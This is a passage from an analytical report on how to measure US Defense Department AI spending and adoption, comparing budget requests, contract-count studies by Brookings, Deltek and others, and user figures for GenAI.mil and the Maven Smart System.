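The AI data centers probably did little better. The bill includes $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters, all of which the administration had wanted to fund through reconciliation. If these and DAWG's $3 billion are all part of the $69 billion, only about $10 billion remains for everything else, which is less than a quarter of the $46.0 billion for the data centers.

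At the start of December, the Pentagon was running on a stopgap law due to expire on December 11. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that Senate leaders wanted to pass another stopgap together with the annual defense policy bill. Another stopgap would not help the new AI programs much, because stopgaps generally continue the previous year's activities and do not extend programs funded through reconciliation.

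Even if Congress had passed the $350 billion, DoD might have taken years to commit it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes DoD for having obligated only 50 percent of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. The kind of data McCormick uses would therefore have shown much less than the request in FY2027, whether or not Congress passed the money. As of December, an article describing $100 billion of "AI and autonomy spending" in FY2027 would have been describing a proposal that Congress had mostly set aside.

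### AI in the operating accounts

Most budget counts also leave out DoD's operation and maintenance accounts, which pay for fuel, repairs, training and many everyday services. A military office that subscribes to an AI tool may well pay for it from these accounts, but Deltek did not search them. Of the $20.9 billion Deltek counted for FY2025, $19.8 billion was in the research account and nearly all the rest was for procurement.

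Adam Lackey argued in July 2026 that AI software depends on these operating accounts, that they are under pressure, and that research totals don't show the problem. The accounts are probably tight. The Senate bill adds $1.7 billion to cover an expected fuel shortage in FY2027, and the Senate Appropriations Committee blames heavy use of the force for a growing backlog of equipment maintenance. Offices that can't afford both fuel and software licenses will probably put fuel first.

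The pressure on AI software specifically is harder to measure because the same accounts cover many other things. For example, the FY2027 reconciliation request included about $45 billion for operation and maintenance, but much of that was for repairing barracks and other buildings.

Lackey's point also means that research spending on AI can fall because a project succeeded. When a prototype works and a military unit starts paying for it as a regular service, the cost can move from the research account to operations. An analyst who follows only research money would then see AI spending fall just as the military began to use the software.

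## AI in contract records and in use

Unlike the budget counts, contract records cover purchases from every account, including operation and maintenance. However, most analysts have to search the contract descriptions to find purchases of AI. Their totals for DoD range from a few hundred million dollars to $90.7 billion, and none is a good measure of how many people in the military use AI.

### The Brookings counts

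The largest total comes from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank that has published three studies of federal AI contracts. *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government* came out in 2022. Larson, Denford and colleagues followed it with *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (2024), and Denford, Dawson and Desouza with *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026). All three are keyword counts, based on searches for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the descriptions in a contract database from the company Leadership Connect.

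Denford and colleagues found 1,743 new federal AI contracts between September 2023 and March 2026, of which DoD had 1,319. DoD's contracts had combined ceilings of $90.7 billion, or 98.9 percent of the federal total. That is equal to more than a fifth of what DoD obligated on all its contracts in FY2020. But federal agencies had obligated only $7.2 billion on the 1,743 contracts, about 8 percent of their potential value.

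They put the growth in DoD's ceilings since the 2024 study at 1,605 percent. Going from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion is actually an increase of about 2,000 percent, but neither number means much, because the three batches cover periods of very different lengths. Monthly averages are a fairer comparison:

| | Oct 2016 to Jan 2022 | Jan 2022 to Sept 2023 | Sept 2023 to Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
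| Length | 63 months | 20 months | 30 months |
| DoD ceilings | $269 million | $4.3 billion | $90.7 billion |
| DoD ceilings per month | $4 million | $216 million | $3.0 billion |
| Federal obligations | $261 million | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Federal obligations per month | $4 million | $34 million | $240 million |

Per month, DoD's ceilings grew about fiftyfold and then fourteenfold. Federal obligations grew about eightfold and then sevenfold, which is still very fast.

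Even these rates are uncertain because the studies give different dates. Larson and colleagues describe the second batch as covering one year, ending in August 2023, rather than 20 months. If that is right, monthly obligations grew about thirteenfold and then only fourfold.

Later studies also revised the starting figures. In 2022 Brookings reported 663 contracts worth more than $1 billion, with DoD accounting for 87 percent of the value in the main industry category. The later studies put this first batch at 472 contracts with ceilings of $355 million. Measured from the original figures, DoD's total would have risen less than fivefold by 2023 instead of sixteenfold.

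Some numbers in the 2026 study seem to be left over from 2024. Denford and colleagues write that two industry categories make up 98 percent of federal AI spending, but the obligations they list for those categories are the 2024 amounts. They total $383 million, about 5 percent of $7.2 billion.

### Ceilings with no money behind them

Contract ceilings can grow much faster than obligations. In the 2024 study, DoD's AI obligations roughly tripled, from $190 million to $557 million, while its ceilings rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion.

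Nearly all of the difference came from contracts on which the government had not committed any money. Larson and colleagues counted 226 such new contracts with ceilings of exactly $15 million and 25 with ceilings of $30 million, for a total potential value of $4.1 billion. All other agencies' AI ceilings totaled only about $240 million, so at least $3.9 billion of this must have been DoD's. Without these contracts, DoD's ceilings would have totaled about $420 million at most, which is less than DoD had obligated, so some of the funded contracts presumably had no ceiling on record.

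Larson and colleagues suggest that officials set these ceilings at the largest amount they were allowed to sign for, so that they could place orders later. The researchers also take the large ceilings as a sign that DoD was moving from experiments to implementation. That conclusion seems premature for contracts under which DoD had not yet ordered anything.

The total for the 2026 batch depends on a few very large contracts. The 2024 study lists 657 DoD contracts in a batch of only 489, probably because it includes the 254 from the first batch. If so, about 400 were new, with an average ceiling of around $11 million. At that average, DoD's 1,319 contracts in the 2026 batch would have added up to about $14 billion. The other $77 billion comes from bigger ceilings. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) names Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC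 as the companies that dominate the total.

The total may include an Army agreement to buy up to $10 billion of software from Palantir, which Gledhill mentions in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* as a sign of how quickly the field is growing. If so, that agreement makes up 11 percent of DoD's $90.7 billion and is more than twice DoD's total for the previous batch.

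The agreements DoD signed in 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are small by comparison. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. If DoD obligated as little on each of the other three at signing as it did on OpenAI's, about $2 million, it committed only about $8 million of the $800 million reported in headlines.

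Some of that potential value may never become spending. In early 2026 the defense secretary labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

### Other counts show slower growth

Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) found more AI spending than Brookings did but almost no growth. Its analysts counted $4.0 billion in defense AI obligations over the three years, and the annual amount was only 1 percent higher in FY2024 than in FY2022. Hays (2024), in *The U.S. defense and homeland security departments have paid $700 million*, an analysis for Fortune, came to a third result:

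| Count of DoD's AI contracts | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Deltek, obligations, FY2022 to FY2024 | $4.0 billion | 1% |
| Hays, awards in the two years after ChatGPT's release | $670 million | 20% |
| Larson and colleagues, obligations up to August 2023 | $557 million | 193% |
| Larson and colleagues, ceilings up to August 2023 | $4.3 billion | about 1,500% |

The growth rates differ partly because Deltek includes new orders under old contracts, while Brookings counts only new contracts. If an office spending $5 million a year on AI under a 2019 contract replaces it with a new contract of the same size, Deltek's total stays the same, but Brookings's newest batch gains $5 million.

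Deltek also seems to use a wider definition of AI. One of the two DoD programs behind its FY2023 peak is called Technology Synchronization of Business Operation Services, which doesn't mention AI. Of the $5.6 billion it counted across the government, $3.5 billion went through Alliant 2, a general contract for information technology services. Orders like these can include a lot of ordinary IT work, so Deltek's $4.0 billion is probably too high as a measure of AI alone.

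For the period up to 2024, the modest growth that Deltek and Hays found is probably a better guide to actual growth than the sixteenfold jump in contract ceilings. Growth may well have sped up since then. Obligations in Brookings's latest count average $2.9 billion a year across the government, compared with $1.9 billion in Deltek's, even though Brookings uses the narrower method. But a few large contracts with "AI" in their descriptions could account for much of that increase.

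### Missing and mistaken labels

Searching contract descriptions can miss well-known AI systems. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million over five years to expand access to the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and battlefield data for commanders. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes Maven as the Pentagon's flagship AI software for this work, but Hays found that government records did not identify the contract as AI. Adding the contract's ceiling to Hays's $670 million total would raise it by 72 percent, or by 10 percent if only the $70 million order that DoD had placed by October 2024 were counted.

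A search can also make the opposite mistake and count a contract because of the vendor's name. In the 2022 Brookings study, only three vendors had more than five contracts: AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences. The search probably picked out at least some of them for their names rather than their work. AI Solutions, a spaceflight engineering company, had 56 contracts with NASA and 10 with DoD. These made up around 70 percent of NASA's contracts in the main industry category, but only about 4 percent of DoD's.

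The effect on dollar totals could be larger. AI Signal Research had the highest potential contract value of any vendor in the first batch, more than $50 million out of $355 million, although not all of its contracts were with DoD. If the search matched the company's name rather than its work, the true starting point was lower and growth since then has been steeper than it appears. No vendor in the second batch had more than four contracts, so the later searches may have corrected the problem.

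In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. Vincent reports that DoD has since renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. If contracting officers adopt the new term in contract descriptions, searches for "AI" will find fewer contracts even if the actual number hasn't fallen. Adding "SI" to the search would bring in unrelated contracts, because it also commonly stands for systems integration.

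A curated list avoids some of these errors. Experts decide which companies and products are AI, then look for contracts that involve them. CSET tried this with data from Govini, a firm that analyzes government contracts. CSET searched by vendor and found 54 contracts with DataRobot, which makes a platform for building AI models. DoD had twice as many of these contracts as the Department of Homeland Security but apparently spent only a seventh as much, partly because DoD's records more often lacked a payment amount.

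A curated list like this would include Maven and leave out AI Solutions. It works less well for big technology companies. CSET found 827 contracts that mention Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which includes AI tools as well as ordinary data storage. As more software companies add AI to their products, a curated list will have the same problem as counting whole programs.

### Users of GenAI.mil and Maven

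The best public evidence that the military uses AI comes from user numbers. In December 2025 DoD opened GenAI.mil, a website where service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models. When the second Trump administration began, about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, according to a senior official. The figures since then are much higher:

| Reported in 2026 | Official figure for GenAI.mil |
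|---|---|
| May | More than 1.3 million people had used it |
| July | Almost 1.7 million users |
| September 23 | 1.7 million had used it, about 500,000 of them almost daily |
| September 24 | More than 2 million users in one week |

The May figure is from the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026), and the July figure is from *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The two September reports appear to contradict each other, because the all-time user total in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) is lower than the one-week count in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). The official Harper quoted was probably repeating the July total.

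About two-thirds of DoD's workforce of 3 million used GenAI.mil in one week. That is clear evidence that the department has adopted chatbots, but it doesn't measure how much they help. A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that an Army corps had used the site to write a set of operations orders in about six weeks instead of nine to twelve months, though officials have an obvious reason to pick their best examples.

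Maven has fewer users, but they are closer to combat. More than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, according to a September headline by Harper. The Washington Post reported that during the war with Iran, the military combined Maven with Anthropic's Claude to sort through classified intelligence, and that the systems suggested hundreds of targets. This is much stronger evidence that the military has fielded AI than any contract total. DoD's leaders have also ordered Maven to become a program of record, a long-term program with its own place in the budget, which should make its costs easier to follow.

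### Project counts and audits

Counts of AI projects are much harder to interpret. In April 2021 DoD gave Congress an inventory of well over 600 projects, including 215 in the Navy, 80 in the Air Force and 33 in the Marine Corps. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) notes that only about 39 of the Navy's projects had procurement funding, so most were still in research. The inventory left out classified projects and anything DoD paid for from its operating accounts, the likely source of funding for a finished software service.

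By February 2026 DoD was reporting 378 AI "use cases," according to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. Use cases are a different unit from the projects counted in 2021, so the figure doesn't show that DoD had less AI than it did then. One use case can be a trial with a dozen participants or a chatbot with two million users. By April, DoD staff had created 100,000 AI agents on GenAI.mil alone.

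DoD may not know how many AI activities it has. Unlike most federal agencies, it doesn't have to publish an inventory of its AI, and GAO chose cases for its April 2026 report from a classified list of more than 200 activities. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had already recommended a better inventory process. The Washington Times (2026), citing another GAO report, wrote that the Pentagon's research office estimates it knows of only 70 to 80 percent of what the military services are developing in AI and several other technologies.

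Oversight of the Pentagon's AI has grown more slowly than its use. The office responsible for the safe and lawful use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy mostly sets targets for speed. Inside Government Contracts (2026) lists its seven "pace-setting projects," which include GenAI.mil, battle-management software and combat simulations. Each has a single leader, and senior officials receive monthly progress reports. The strategy also calls for access to new AI models within 30 days of their public release, but DoD could meet that deadline even if no unit found the models useful. The strategy also instructs DoD to measure how new AI affects missions, which would produce better evidence if DoD published the results.

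In August 2025, former Pentagon officials Plumb and Horowitz argued in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) that DoD was failing to move from pilots to wide use. They described DoD's new agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as "stuck in experimentation mode." Because of GenAI.mil, that criticism no longer applies to office chatbots. They cited as a counterexample a command-and-control program that reached a basic working version in eighteen months and worldwide deployment six months later. Plumb had led the office in charge of the program, so she was not a neutral judge, but the case suggests that software can reach the field faster than contract totals usually respond to new priorities.

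### Why AI can spread with little visible spending

Chatbots are cheap compared with most things the Pentagon buys. If DoD paid a hypothetical $100 a year for each of two million GenAI.mil users, it would spend $200 million a year, the ceiling of just one of the 2025 agreements. The Army turned down a proposal for more expensive AI, targeting software for its planned XM-30 combat vehicle. Officials told GAO that the license would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. At those prices, the software for roughly 1,700 vehicles would have cost more than twice as much as chatbots for two million people.

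Agencies also acquire AI inside products they buy for other reasons. GAO reports that the General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance and found that the vendor had added a chatbot without being asked. A description of that purchase would probably mention maintenance but not AI. This is likely to happen often at DoD, where an official told the Washington Examiner to assume that all new technology will include some AI.

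Heavy use eventually costs money, because every answer from a model takes computing power. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, warned in September that DoD and industry don't have enough of it, and that DoD needs to choose models of the right size to reduce costs. But those costs may not appear in an AI count either. DoD can buy computing through its general cloud contract with Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, worth up to $9 billion, and an order for more computing power doesn't have to specify what the computers will run.
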